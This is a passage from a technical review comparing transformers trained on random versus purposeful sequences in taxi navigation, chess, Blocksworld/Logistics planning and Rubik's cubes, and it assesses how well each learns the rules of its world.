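Balogh and Jelasity call the cut-off "ad hoc" and avoid it by searching for legal sequences after which the network makes an illegal move. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies the measures to the network's internal activations, and scores compression by the overlap between the sets of neurons that two sequences activate.

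Vafa and colleagues also tested other cut-offs, but none made any of the networks look perfect on every measure. At one in a million, compression rose to 0.70 for both planned-route networks and 0.99 for the random-walk network, while the random-walk network's recall fell from 1.00 to 0.11. The shortest-path network had the highest recall of the three, at 0.29. Even illegal turns pass at such a low cut-off, and a network that accepts almost everything scores well on compression but is bad at distinguishing.

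They also ran a version with no probability cut-off, accepting only the most likely token at each step. In this version a planner's preferences do not reduce compression, because two routes to the same state should lead to the same best turn. The shortest-path network scored 0.14 and the random-walk network 0.40, so the cut-off does not account for all of the difference.

### Where the random-walk network goes wrong

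In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas disputed the conclusion that even the random-walk network had an incoherent map. Using the networks that Vafa and colleagues had released, they averaged each network's activations over many visits to each intersection, then tested whether these averages could identify the taxi's position on new routes. In the random-walk network, the averages identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

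The network also uses this information. Beckmann and colleagues placed the taxi one move from its destination, then edited the activations to represent a different intersection, also one move from it but in another direction. For 94% of intersections, the network picked the correct turn for the edited position in more than half of the trials. Probes also predicted which intersection each legal turn would lead to, with 89% accuracy at intersections excluded from their training.

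Beckmann and colleagues trace the impossible streets the network generated to the way it stores positions. The directions representing 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions of its activations, so they overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, another intersection's signal can become stronger, and the network then makes a turn that is legal there but not at its true position. On a map drawn from the network's routes, each such error appears as a street that does not exist.

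Many of these slips are harmless because intersections with the same exits tend to have similar representations. The harmful ones occur mostly in situations that almost never appeared in the training data. The map-drawing test used trips with a median distance of 32 moves between origin and destination, compared with 9 in the random corpus. In Beckmann and colleagues' version of the test, only 5.4% of states were at least 60 moves into a route and still at least 20 moves from the destination, but these states produced 57% of the illegal turns.

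Their results also change how to interpret the compression score. They inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the compression test. In every pair, the network represented the correct shared intersection when the two routes met. The disagreements arose later, during the continuations. To confirm this, they kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and moved only the destination. Compression was 0.98 when the destination was at most four moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60.

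The test is severe. Thirty continuations of about 60 moves each involve roughly 1,800 checks, so if the checks were independent, a disagreement rate of only one in 2,600 would lower the score to about 0.50. The score can also be misleadingly high for a bad network. Early in a training run that Beckmann and colleagues followed, fewer than 2% of the network's routes stayed on real streets, yet its compression score was 0.40 because its mistakes were consistent.

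Strengthening the signal for the true position after each move raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69 and the success rate in the harsher 75% detour test from 63% to 72%. The model therefore fails in some cases because it loses track of its position, but many failures remained after the intervention.

### The planned-route networks on their own routes

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three released networks. They fitted and tested the position measure on each network's own kind of route, so the comparison no longer depends on test routes of a different kind or on the cut-off.

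| Measure (Beckmann and colleagues) | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where editing position usually redirects the turn | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Correct next intersection found by probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with the full set of legal turns recovered | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |

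This is the best evidence that the random-walk network learned a better world model, and it agrees with the original ranking. The exact figures probably understate what the shortest-path network represents, because Beckmann and colleagues developed their methods on the random-walk network. When they trained a probe on the shortest-path network, it found the current position 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averages. But editing along the probe's directions worked less well than editing along the averages, so they found no strong evidence that the shortest-path network uses this position information as the random-walk network does.

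### Changing the learner

The corpus is only part of the explanation if a different learner can learn a better map from the same walks. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) reports training narrower networks on the random corpus for six passes instead of one, because performance had not settled after the first. Ordinary next-token prediction then reached a compression score of 0.65.

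They also added a second task, training the network to make its next internal state predictable from its current one and the next token. This favours keeping a compact running summary of the route over repeatedly searching its history. Compression rose to 0.71, and the share of valid routes under 75% random detours rose from 85% to 95%. Another objective, JTP, which trains the network on several future tokens at once, lowered compression to 0.32. So with the corpus, architecture and number of passes fixed, changing the training objective moved compression by almost as much as switching from planned routes to random walks had in the original experiment.

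Those differences may come partly from how Teoh and colleagues measured compression. When Beckmann and colleagues scored two of the same networks with the original test code, they got 0.52 for ordinary training and 0.56 with the added task. The larger original network also scored 0.52. Training a narrower network for longer helped more clearly with detours, where success in the harsher version of the test rose from 63% to 78%.

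### Routes on small grids

*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-2 networks trained on a million examples each. Each example used a four-by-four grid with new random names for its sixteen places, so a network had to work out the layout from its input sequence. One network learned to continue random walks. Another received a walk that visited every place once and learned to write the shortest path between two of those places.

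The random-walk network developed something like a coordinate system. It still completed closed loops perfectly when Baumgartner and colleagues erased all information from the past direction tokens at the eighth of its twelve layers or later, so by then it had already combined its movements into a position. The shortest-path network depended on the individual directions through every layer. On five-by-five grids, the random-walk network predicted valid next steps with 98.3% accuracy, while the shortest-path network solved only 3.6% of trips from one edge to the opposite edge.

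The comparison was not fair, even though both networks had the same number of examples. The random-walk network learned from every step of a 120-step walk, while the shortest-path network learned only from the answer, which was about four places long. The random-walk network made 2 passes through its data and the shortest-path network made 12. Writing a complete shortest path is also harder than naming one valid step.

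A third network is more informative. Baumgartner and colleagues continued training the shortest-path network on the same kind of task, but introduced each grid with random walks instead of orderly tours. The network still learned to write shortest paths, and its success on edge-to-edge trips across the larger grids rose to 78%. The extra training may have helped, but the result suggests that a model trained on purposeful targets can generalise well when the rest of the data is varied. The network still relied on the direction tokens, so its method did not become more map-like.

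### A compass without a planner

Most of these measurements concern the street map, but Beckmann and colleagues also looked for the mechanism that takes the taxi to its destination. They found what they call a goal compass in all three Manhattan networks. To locate it, they grouped moments on many routes by the direction of the destination and averaged the activations in each group. The averages define a plane in which the angle represents that direction.

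In the random-walk network, setting the angle by hand made the taxi travel in the chosen direction, with a median error of 18 degrees over up to 12 moves. Removing the plane left more than 99% of the taxi's turns legal, but its success rate for destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. In this network, the ability to choose legal turns is therefore separable from the ability to choose turns that lead to the destination. The same steering test gave errors of 26 degrees for the shortest-path network and 23 for the noisy one, so training on planned routes did not make steering more accurate.

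The compass comes close to goal-directed structure as defined earlier, because it represents a target and favours turns that lead towards it. But the target comes from the destination token at the start of the sequence, and nothing in these tests suggests that the network prefers one destination to another. The destination token helps a network predict the route whether or not anyone planned it.

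Beckmann and colleagues found one more direction in the random-walk network's activations, which controls how much its routes wander. Normally its successful routes were 3.72 times as long as the shortest possible ones. Pushing the activations along this direction cut that ratio to 1.26, while the share of routes that ended at the destination fell from 95% to 89%. The network could produce nearly direct routes even though every walk in its training data came from a program that chose streets at random.

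## Chess: human and engine games against random games

In Othello and in Manhattan, networks seemed to learn the rules of their world better from random sequences than from purposeful ones. In chess, by contrast, Balogh and Jelasity (February 2026) found that a network trained on 16 million human games failed far less often than one trained on 10 million random games, but much of the difference comes from how long the test games lasted and what counted as a failure.

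### Six corpora, one design

Balogh and Jelasity used a GPT-2 network with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, and trained each copy for three passes through its corpus. Three of the corpora contain random legal games: 500,000, 2 million and 10 million of them. The other three are agent-generated:

- 500,000 high-quality games from a collection called Millionbase
- 8 million games in which Stockfish, a chess program of superhuman strength, played White against programs of varying strength
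- 16 million games between people on the website Lichess

No game is longer than 150 moves, counting White's and Black's moves separately. Training on each corpus with four objectives gave 24 networks. The results below are for ordinary next-token prediction unless another objective is named.

The two corpora of 500,000 games allow the equal-sized comparison that was missing for Othello. The network trained on random games chose a legal move 96.3% of the time on new random games, and the network trained on expert games did so 96.4% of the time on new expert games. With the largest corpora, the rates were 99.86% for random games and 99.85% for human games.

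The gap between the two Othello networks was much larger than the gap between the chess networks. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship network did badly because it was trained on so few games. The chess figures support this explanation, although each network was again tested only on its own kind of game.

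### Opponents that look for mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity wanted a harder test, so they checked whether each network was sound, meaning that the move it rates most probable, which is the one it plays, is always legal. A sound network need not recognise every legal move. They chose this standard, which is weaker than recovering the rules exactly, partly for theoretical reasons. A 1967 result shows that no learner can be guaranteed to recover a set of rules exactly from examples alone, even for quite simple languages. More recent work shows that always producing valid sequences is possible under reasonable assumptions.

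Checking every legal sequence is impossible, so they had programs play White against the network and try to bring about a mistake. The strongest program, the *illegal-move oracle*, examines each of its own legal moves and finds the most probable illegal reply. It then plays the move $a$ that maximises

$$\max_{b\notin W(sa)} M(b\mid sa).$$

Here $M(b\mid sa)$ is the probability the network gives to reply $b$ after sequence $s$ and move $a$, and $W(sa)$ is the set of legal replies. Suppose White has two possible moves, and the network's most probable illegal reply has a probability of 0.02 after the first and 0.30 after the second. The oracle plays the second move, even if that move loses a queen.

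Another program chooses the move that most increases the error of a board probe. A third plays the move to which the network assigns the lowest probability, a method taken from Vafa and colleagues' Manhattan detour test. For comparison, Balogh and Jelasity added a random mover and a program that plays the legal move for White to which the network assigns the highest probability. Each program played 1,000 games against each network, starting from ten-move openings taken from that network's training corpus.

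None of the 24 networks was sound. The oracle beat the network trained on 10 million random games in 97% of games, although 99.86% of that network's moves were legal in ordinary test games.

### Why the human-games network seemed better

Against the random mover, the network trained on 10 million random games failed in 67% of games, while the one trained on 16 million human games failed in 11%. When the training sets had 500,000 games each, the failure rates were 95% for random games and 82% for expert games. These rates include games in which the network wrongly predicted that play was over. An appendix counts illegal moves separately.

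| Training games | All failures | Illegal moves | False endings | Average length, in moves | Illegal moves per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 60.9% | 25.1% | 79.0 | 77 |
| 500,000 expert | 82.3% | 72.4% | 3.5% | 65.4 | 111 |
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 106.5 | 9 |
| 8 million Stockfish | 14.9% | 12.1% | 1.1% | 51.8 | 23 |
| 16 million human | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 50.4 | 10 |

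The percentages are shares of games. The last column divides the share of games with an illegal move by the average game length, because longer games have more moves that could be illegal.

At 500,000 games the order changes, and the network trained on random games makes fewer illegal moves. The network trained on 10 million random games makes illegal moves less often than the Stockfish network, whose corpus is nearly as large, and about as rarely as the network trained on 16 million human games. These rates give little support to the idea that human play teaches the rules better.

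The two kinds of failure account for only part of the total, 25.7 of 67.3 percentage points for the largest random corpus, and Balogh and Jelasity do not explain the rest. The unexplained part tends to be largest where games run longest. Balogh and Jelasity also report that many networks suddenly become unreliable after move 150, the limit in the training data, so most of the unexplained failures probably happened after that move. A network that imitates competent players presumably checkmates a random opponent well before move 150, while one that imitates random players often lets the game go on much longer.

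Length may not be the whole explanation. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the study with networks of another design, LLaMA, which made most of their errors before move 150. The random mover still caused failures in 70% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games, compared with 23% against the network trained on human games. Balogh and Jelasity do not separate illegal moves from false endings in these results, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from illegal moves.

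False endings are harder to interpret because about 70% of the human games stop before the rules require it, usually by resignation or agreed draw. A network that learns to stop in such positions has learned a real pattern in its corpus, but the test counts this as a mistake. When White played the network's own top-ranked moves, the network trained on human games gave a false ending in 21.2% of games and an illegal move in only 3.0%. Resignations can't explain all the false endings, because the Stockfish corpus contains no resignations and its network still gave false endings in 13.6% of such games.

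The random mover also gives networks trained on random games an advantage, because half of the moves in its games resemble their training data. The equal-sized comparison therefore doesn't prove that random games are better training data for every position, but it does remove the apparent evidence that human and engine games are better.

### Starting from unfamiliar positions

Balogh and Jelasity themselves doubted that the human-games network was as reliable as it looked, because they suspected that it kept steering play back towards positions like those in its corpus. Good players consider only a few moves in most positions, so a network that predicts their moves can concentrate its probability on a few familiar continuations and seldom has to evaluate an unfamiliar one.

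To test this, they replaced the familiar ten-move openings with random legal ones that were not in the training data and lasted 20, 40 or 60 moves, counting both sides. The illegal-move oracle had beaten the human-games network in about 39% of games from familiar openings. It beat the network in 67% of games after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. Failures against the random mover rose from 11% to 50%.

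This is good evidence that the network had not learned rules it could apply equally well anywhere on the board. It does not show that the network trained on random games was better, because the oracle beat that network in 97% of games from familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity also did not start the random-games networks from human openings, which would have completed the comparison.

A game that starts after a 60-move opening also has only 90 moves left before move 150, when the networks become unreliable, compared with 140 after the usual opening. Random openings may lengthen the rest of the game too. Karvonen found that 20 random moves at the start cut his chess network's win rate against a weak setting of Stockfish from 69.6% to 16.7%, possibly because the network then predicted weak play. Human openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves would show how much of the increase comes from unfamiliar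 positions and how much from length.

Still, a network can learn something about situations missing from its training data. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes chess networks trained only on games without a check, which made up 9.1% of the original games. The networks were tested at the first check in new games, where one possible defence is to put a piece between the attacker and the king. A network with 9.7 million parameters ranked a legal block above an unsafe move by the same piece in 77% of comparisons, while ranking the moves by how often they occur gave 56%. The network had seen no replies to check, so it must have carried over something from other positions, though its answers were still far from reliable.

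### One legal move or all of them

The difference between soundness and full recovery of the rules explains much of the apparent conflict with the Manhattan results. In the earlier position, after e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6, White has 27 legal moves. Suppose a network gives five of them probabilities above 0.01, with f1b5 the most likely, and gives the other 22 almost no probability. It passes the soundness test because f1b5 is legal, but it has not distinguished f1a6, a legal blunder, from f1f5, which is impossible.

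Vafa and colleagues' compression and distinction measures test for that separation over sequences of moves as well as single moves. Their three Manhattan networks performed about equally well when judged only on their top choices.

Balogh and Jelasity could make the same comparison on their chess networks. They took the set $W_M(s)$ of moves to which a network gives a probability of at least 0.01 and measured its overlap with the legal moves:

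$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|W(s)\cap W_M(s)|}{|W(s)\cup W_M(s)|}.$$

In the example, the overlap is 5/27, or about 0.19, even though all five moves are legal. By this measure, the networks trained on random games agreed better with the rules than those trained on human and engine games, the same order as in Manhattan. But like distinction recall in Manhattan, this measure depends on a cut-off and lowers a network's score for predicting experts well.

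The small size of the championship corpus is a more likely reason for the original Othello error rates. The distinction does not explain them, because Li and colleagues also checked only whether the model's top choice was legal.

### Teaching every legal move

In ordinary training, the target is the move the player made. Balogh and Jelasity also tried a *probability-distribution objective*, which uses the same games but replaces the player's move with all the legal possibilities. The network learns to give equal probability to every square that holds a movable piece and then, given the starting square, to every legal destination for that piece.

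In the position above, White can move a piece from 12 squares, and the bishop on f1 has five destinations. The target probability of f1a6 is therefore

$$\frac{1}{12}\times\frac{1}{5}=\frac{1}{60},$$

the same as for f1b5. The rook on h1 has only one legal move, to g1, so that move gets a target probability of 1/12. A program choosing uniformly among whole moves would give each of them 1/27. The new target is thus not quite the same as random play, but it gives no preference to good moves over bad ones.

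This design partly separates the positions in expert games from the moves the experts chose. The experts still determined which positions occur, but their next move no longer affects the target. The design changes the training data as well as the learner, because a program that implements the rules of chess has to supply the list of legal moves. Each position then provides much more information about the rules than the game record alone.

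On ordinary test games, the new objective reduced illegal moves from 0.15% to 0.02% for the network trained on human games, and from 0.23% to 0.09% for the one trained on Stockfish games. The rate for the network trained on 10 million random games hardly changed, going from 0.14% to 0.15%. This is roughly as expected, because a large random corpus already contains many different legal moves from similar positions. The players' preferences had apparently kept the other two networks from learning part of the rules, and replacing those preferences in the training target helped.

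Against the random mover, the human-games network made about 11 illegal moves per 10,000, compared with 10 under ordinary training. Its failure rate rose much more, from 11% to 91%, but illegal moves accounted for only 15.1 percentage points of the 91%. Its games also lasted 132 moves on average instead of 50. The network no longer had a reason to prefer a winning move, so its games probably continued until the collapse after move 150.

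Balogh and Jelasity regard the longer survival as evidence that the objective teaches the rules more directly. That is doubtful when the opponent moves at random, because games also last longer when the network fails to win. Their games against the illegal-move oracle are better evidence. The oracle defeated the network trained on 10 million random games almost every time under either objective, but it needed an average of 81 moves when the network had learned all the legal possibilities, compared with 51 under the other objective.

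More complete targets did not make up for a small corpus. When networks trained on 500,000 expert games were taught all the legal possibilities, the share of games against the random mover that ended in an illegal move rose from 72.4% to 98.9%, and the games became shorter. Balogh and Jelasity also found that the kinds of mistake changed. Under ordinary training, networks trained on the large human and engine corpora mostly made illegal pawn moves. Those taught all the legal possibilities erred most often with the king, as did the networks trained on random games. The change in target may have affected which positions the networks reached as well as what they learned.

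Balogh and Jelasity tested only how well the networks had learned the rules, not whether they had a goal. The probability-distribution objective would be useful for testing that, because both versions of a network are trained on the same games between players trying to win, but only one is trained to predict the moves those players chose. Researchers could examine both versions for a representation of winning that influences play.

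### Does the network use its board?

Under the remaining two objectives, each network had to predict either the next token or all the legal possibilities, while also making the board readable by a linear probe at its last layer. If a more accurate representation of the board helped the network choose legal moves, this extra task should have made it more reliable.

It made the probes almost perfect but had little effect on the moves. For the human-games network, the probe's accuracy rose from 97.0% to 100.0% after rounding, while the share of legal moves on ordinary test games went from 99.85% to 99.83%. The opponent designed to make the probe misread the board was also weak, and sometimes caused fewer failures than the program that played the network's top-ranked moves. It did reduce the probe's accuracy, so a failure to disrupt the board reading does not fully explain its weakness.

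Balogh and Jelasity then checked the illegal moves that this opponent had caused. If the network had moved according to a mistaken board, its illegal moves should often have been legal on the board that the probe read from the activations. Only 19% of the human-games network's illegal moves were legal on that board, and only 14% of those by the network trained on 10 million random games. They also calculated which small changes to the last layer would improve the board reading and which would improve the next-token prediction. The two directions were nearly at right angles, so a small step towards a better board reading would barely affect the prediction.

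They conclude that the extracted boards have no causal role in next-token prediction in most of their networks. That seems to conflict with Karvonen's results. He trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million Lichess games, then used linear probes to edit the activations so that they represented a board without the piece the network was about to move. The list of moves stayed the same. In 5,000 positions, the share of moves that were legal on the altered board rose from 41.0% to 90.4% for the 8-layer network and from 40.5% to 92.0% for the 16-layer network.

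This is strong evidence that a network trained on human play can use an internal representation of the board. It fills part of the gap left by the Othello experiments, where Karvonen notes that similar methods worked poorly on the network trained on human games. The edits were imperfect and sometimes blurred neighbouring pieces, but they could not have had so large an effect if the network did not use that representation to choose moves.

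Both findings can be right because they concern different layers. Balogh and Jelasity read the board only at the last layer, just before the network's prediction. Karvonen's probes were most accurate at the sixth layer of an eight-layer network and the twelfth layer of a sixteen-layer one. The network could use the board at these earlier layers to compute its move, leaving a trace at the last layer that is still readable but no longer affects the result. Balogh and Jelasity's tests therefore show that an accurate final-layer probe is poor evidence of soundness, but they do not rule out that the network uses the board in earlier layers.

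All 24 original networks and the 24 LLaMA versions are public in Hugging Face's *chess-models* collection. Applying Karvonen's edits to the middle layers would show whether the networks trained on random games rely more on an internal board than those trained on human games do.

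## Planning puzzles: optimal plans against random action sequences

A planning puzzle has rules, like a board game, but each problem also comes with a stated goal, so researchers can check separately whether a model follows the rules and whether it reaches the goal. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) used two such puzzles to compare equal numbers of optimal plans and random action sequences. Random data had seemed to teach the rules better in Othello and Manhattan. In the planning puzzles, random data again taught the rules better on one measure, but there was no difference on another, and optimal plans did better when the problems were larger.

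### Blocks and packages

In Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges blocks on a table. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. The arm holds one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top. In Logistics, an airplane carries packages between places in two cities, and the actions are flying, loading and unloading.

Suppose block A sits on block B, and block C stands beside them. Three blocks give 18 conceivable actions, but only two are valid here: lifting A off B and picking up C. If the goal is a tower with C on A and A on B, the shortest plan is to pick up C and stack it on A, so lifting A is valid but doesn't help.

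Each training example contains a goal, a starting state and a list of actions. Emami and colleagues created the agent-generated corpus by giving problems to Fast Downward, a widely used planning program. They call its plans optimal, although its heuristic search may sometimes return a slightly longer plan than necessary. For the random walks, a program chose uniformly among the valid actions for two to five steps, and the final state was recorded as the goal. A third corpus came from random walks that could not revisit a state. These walks were also generated without a goal, but they look more like plans because their actions never undo earlier ones.

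Emami and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, meaning they continued training the finished model on the new examples. They repeated each run with three random seeds. On new problems with three to five blocks, all three versions reached nearly every goal.

### Outputs and internals

Emami and colleagues tested a model's outputs by having it write a plan, stopping at a random step, and listing every action one could name at that point, valid or not. To score each action, they appended it to the partial plan and averaged the log-probabilities the model gave to the action's tokens. The model passed on that plan only if every valid action scored higher than every invalid one.

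They also recorded the activations at the tokens of each appended action and trained a linear probe at every layer to classify the action as valid or invalid. Invalid actions often made up more than 90% of the total, so a probe could be highly accurate by always answering "invalid". Emami and colleagues therefore used the F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of actions the probe labels valid that really are valid, and $R$ is the share of valid actions it finds.

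| Measure (Emami and colleagues) | Random walks | No-revisit walks | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals reached, 3–5 blocks | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| All valid actions ranked above all invalid ones, Blocksworld | 80% | 36% | 9% |
| The same, Logistics | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| Best probe score for action validity | about 1.0 | about 1.0 | about 1.0 |
| Goals reached, 6 blocks | 0% | 53% | 59% |
| Plans with only valid actions, 6 blocks | 72% | 53% | 64% |
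| Goals reached, 8 blocks | 0% | 6% | 14% |
| Plans with only valid actions, 8 blocks | 55% | 14% | 23% |

Like some of the chess and Manhattan measures, the ranking test penalises a model for predicting its corpus well. In the example with three blocks, an ideal predictor of optimal plans assigns a probability of 1 to picking up C and 0 to lifting A, the same as it assigns to an impossible action.

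An ordinary random walk, however, can lift A, put it back and then build the tower in four steps. If lengths from two to five are equally likely, 2 out of every 23 random walks from this start to this goal begin by lifting A. An ideal predictor of random walks therefore gives that action a probability of about 9%, well above any invalid action. A no-revisit walk can only follow the shortest plan. It cannot begin by lifting A, because every route from there to the goal passes through the starting state again.

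A model could therefore learn the rules perfectly from no-revisit walks and still fail the test on this problem. Emami and colleagues likewise suggest the score fell from 80% to 36% because the no-revisit rule excludes some valid actions. No agent produced either kind of walk, so an agent's purpose cannot explain the fall. The ranking score seems to depend heavily on how many useless but legal actions a corpus contains.

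### Where the probe's answer comes from

The probe results, which do not have this problem, show no disadvantage for optimal plans. By the middle layers, a linear probe could separate valid from invalid actions almost perfectly in every version. Emami and colleagues conclude that a model can represent the difference internally even when its output probabilities do not reflect it.

It is less clear that fine-tuning created this representation. Gemma had already been trained on a vast amount of text and code, and Blocksworld has been a standard example in AI teaching for decades, so the information might have been there before fine-tuning. Emami and colleagues report no probe of Gemma from that stage, which would have served as a baseline, as the untrained network did for Othello.

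Emami and colleagues also did not test whether changing the representation changes the plan, and they acknowledge that the representation may play no part in planning. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found similar hidden information in a model trained on records of searches for arithmetic expressions. As the model wrote more of its search, a probe could predict more accurately whether the final answer would be correct.

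Probes for individual facts about the state were much less successful. In the Blocksworld model trained on random walks, a probe detected with perfect accuracy whether the arm was empty but could not reliably identify which block was on which. Emami and colleagues take this as a sign that the model recovered only part of the world model.

The method may explain some of this gap. Emami and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens of one appended action. Whether the arm can lift A off B depends only on A, B and the arm, so the activations for those tokens need not contain the position of every other block.

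### Six blocks

Emami and colleagues next tested the Blocksworld models on 261 problems with six to ten blocks from PlanBench, a public collection of planning problems. The model trained on ordinary random walks reached none of the goals, although it had the best ranking score on the smaller problems. The version trained on no-revisit walks reached 53% of the six-block goals, and the version trained on optimal plans reached 59%. This difference means little because the optimal-plan version's results had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points between seeds.

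The random-walk model usually wrote a legal plan that did not reach the goal. At six blocks, 72% of its plans contained only valid actions, a higher share than for either of the other versions.

Plan length could explain much of this. Moving a block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to set it down. A training walk has at most five actions, enough to move two blocks and lift a third, but many six-block problems need more. If the model wrote plans of the length it had trained on, they would end before reaching the goal. They would also have fewer chances for an illegal move, which could account for the high share of valid plans.

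Ordinary walks also revisit states. When Emami and colleagues sampled walks of up to eleven steps, the number of distinct states was typically only 80% of the walk's length, so many walks ended closer to their start than their length suggests. Emami and colleagues attribute the zero result to the large difference between the random walks and the test problems, but they did not test the effects of block count and plan length separately. Testing the same model on six-block goals no more than five steps away would separate the two.

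### What remained unmatched

This comparison improves on most of the earlier ones by using equal numbers of plans. Emami and colleagues cut the random corpora to the size of the optimal ones, about 21,900 plans for Blocksworld and 16,200 for Logistics. They did not match plan length or the number of distinct goals. Before the cut, each random corpus had 1,013 distinct goals in Blocksworld and about 3,000 in Logistics, while the optimal corpora had 500 and 320.

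These totals can be compared with the number of possible states. Three blocks have 22 states, 13 with the arm empty and 9 with the arm holding a block. Four blocks have 125 and five have 866, for a total of 1,013. Both kinds of random walk therefore ended in every possible state.

No-revisit walks may have succeeded on larger problems because each one travelled farther from its start, giving the model examples of longer paths to a goal. Emami and colleagues credit better state coverage, but that seems less likely, since ordinary walks already ended in every state and the no-revisit walks as a whole could hardly have reached more.

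The Logistics totals suggest that the difference in goals is partly a matter of description. If there are four places, there are $4^3+4^4=320$ ways to distribute three or four packages among them. Including the airplane's position and the possibility that a package is on board gives

$$4\times5^3+4\times5^4=3000$$

complete states. The planner's goals probably specified only where the packages should end up, and covered every possibility. The random walks' goals specified everything, including where the airplane stopped. That would make the goals more detailed without making the deliveries more varied.

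Gemma's original training text is a bigger obstacle to using this study to explain where goal-directed behaviour comes from. People wrote much of that text for their own purposes, so the version fine-tuned on random walks had still learned from agent-generated data. Its ability to reach a stated goal might come from that text, from the goal labels on the walks, or from both. Training a network from scratch would have removed this problem. Emami and colleagues tried this with one about the size of GPT-2, but had trouble getting it to perform reasonably well.

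### Rules without a planner inside

Training from scratch works better when the network only has to learn the rules. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers on random action sequences and then extracted rules that an ordinary planning program could use.

STRIPS is a standard way of writing such rules. It describes a state $s$ as the set of facts that are true, and gives each action $a$ three lists: the facts it requires, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. A valid action changes the state to

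$$s'=(s\cup\mathrm{add}(a))\setminus\mathrm{del}(a).$$

Stacking A on B requires that the arm is holding A and that nothing is on B. The action deletes those two facts and adds three: A is on B, nothing is on A, and the arm is empty.

Núñez-Molina and colleagues generated 100,000 training sequences for each puzzle. They chose valid and invalid actions with equal probability, without pursuing a goal, and labelled each action as valid or invalid. To classify an action correctly, a network has to find the most recent earlier action that affected each fact the new action requires. If that earlier action deleted the fact, the new action is invalid.

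They designed the attention in their main network to favour the most recent match. Attention is the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token affects the current one. If $S(i,j)$ is a number from 0 to 1 for how relevant action $j$ is to action $i$, the weight is

$$S'(i,j)=S(i,j)\prod_{k=j+1}^{i-1}\bigl(1-S(i,k)\bigr).$$

Each later action that is also relevant reduces the weight on $j$. If every score is either 0 or 1, only the latest relevant action keeps any weight.

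So that they could extract the rules, Núñez-Molina and colleagues included test actions in the training data, one for each fact, each valid exactly when its fact is true. After training, they appended each test action at every point in the training sequences, and the network's predictions gave them a complete reconstructed state at each step. They counted a fact as a requirement of an action if it was true at least 95% of the times that action occurred, and worked out the action's effects from the most common changes.

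They gave a planning program these rules, along with new starting states and goals. The program solved every test problem in the larger versions of Blocksworld, Logistics, a ferry puzzle and a sliding-tile puzzle, and 98% of those in a seven-by-seven maze. Plans for eight blocks had up to 54 actions, although no training sequence had more than 50 ordinary actions. In a separate test with eight blocks, 1,000 training sequences were enough for perfect planning.

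Random action sequences were therefore enough for the network to learn rules that support long, purposeful plans. The network did not need to represent a preferred outcome, because the experimenters supplied the goal and the planning program did the search. The experimenters also provided more information than a plain random walk contains, including invalid actions labelled as such and a list of the facts worth tracking.

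Labelled mistakes can also help a network that generates routes itself. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) added them to a corpus of correct paths through small mazes. Half of the training sequences showed a path crossing a wall, followed by a token that meant "abort". This reduced the share of generated routes that crossed a wall from 22.5% to 9.4%, although the model aborted some of those attempts instead of solving them.

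Núñez-Molina and colleagues also compared learners on the same kind of data. In Blocksworld, a transformer with standard attention classified every action correctly in 99.4% of the training sequences, but in only 24% of the test sequences, which were up to four times as long. The rules extracted from its answers on short sequences still produced perfect plans. Like the network trained on random walks in Manhattan, it had learned the rules but became unreliable on long sequences.

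Núñez-Molina and colleagues also built a network whose parameters corresponded directly to the lists in STRIPS. It could express the right rules, but the rules it learned for eight blocks solved only 53% of the planning problems on average. They suspect that the rigid design made training harder.

### Random turns before solutions

In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to solve Rubik's cubes without an outside planner. Every turn of a Rubik's cube is legal in every position, so a network cannot do well just by learning which moves are legal.

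The basic training text contained scrambled cubes with their shortest solutions. Some networks first trained on random turns, predicting the colour of every square after each turn. Others trained on the solutions alone but predicted both the next turn and the resulting colours. Gupta and colleagues then trained some of the networks further with reinforcement learning. Each network attempted a scrambled cube several times, and the training made successful attempts more likely.

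The table gives the share of standard three-by-three-by-three cubes that each network solved using at most three turns more than necessary.

| Training (Gupta and colleagues) | Half of the solutions | All of the solutions | Half, then reward on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Random turns first, then solutions | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Solutions with colour prediction | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

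Doubling the number of solutions barely helped, while teaching the network how turns change the cube helped a lot. But the highest scores came from networks that never trained on random turns, so the main benefit on this cube seems to come from predicting the colours rather than from the randomness of the turns.

The result differs on the smaller two-by-two-by-two cube. After reward training, networks that started with random turns found a shortest solution 18.8% of the time, compared with 10.4% for colour prediction on solutions and 8.0% for solutions only. Random turns may have exposed the network to useful states that shortest solutions miss. They also added an extra set of training sequences, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of their variety.

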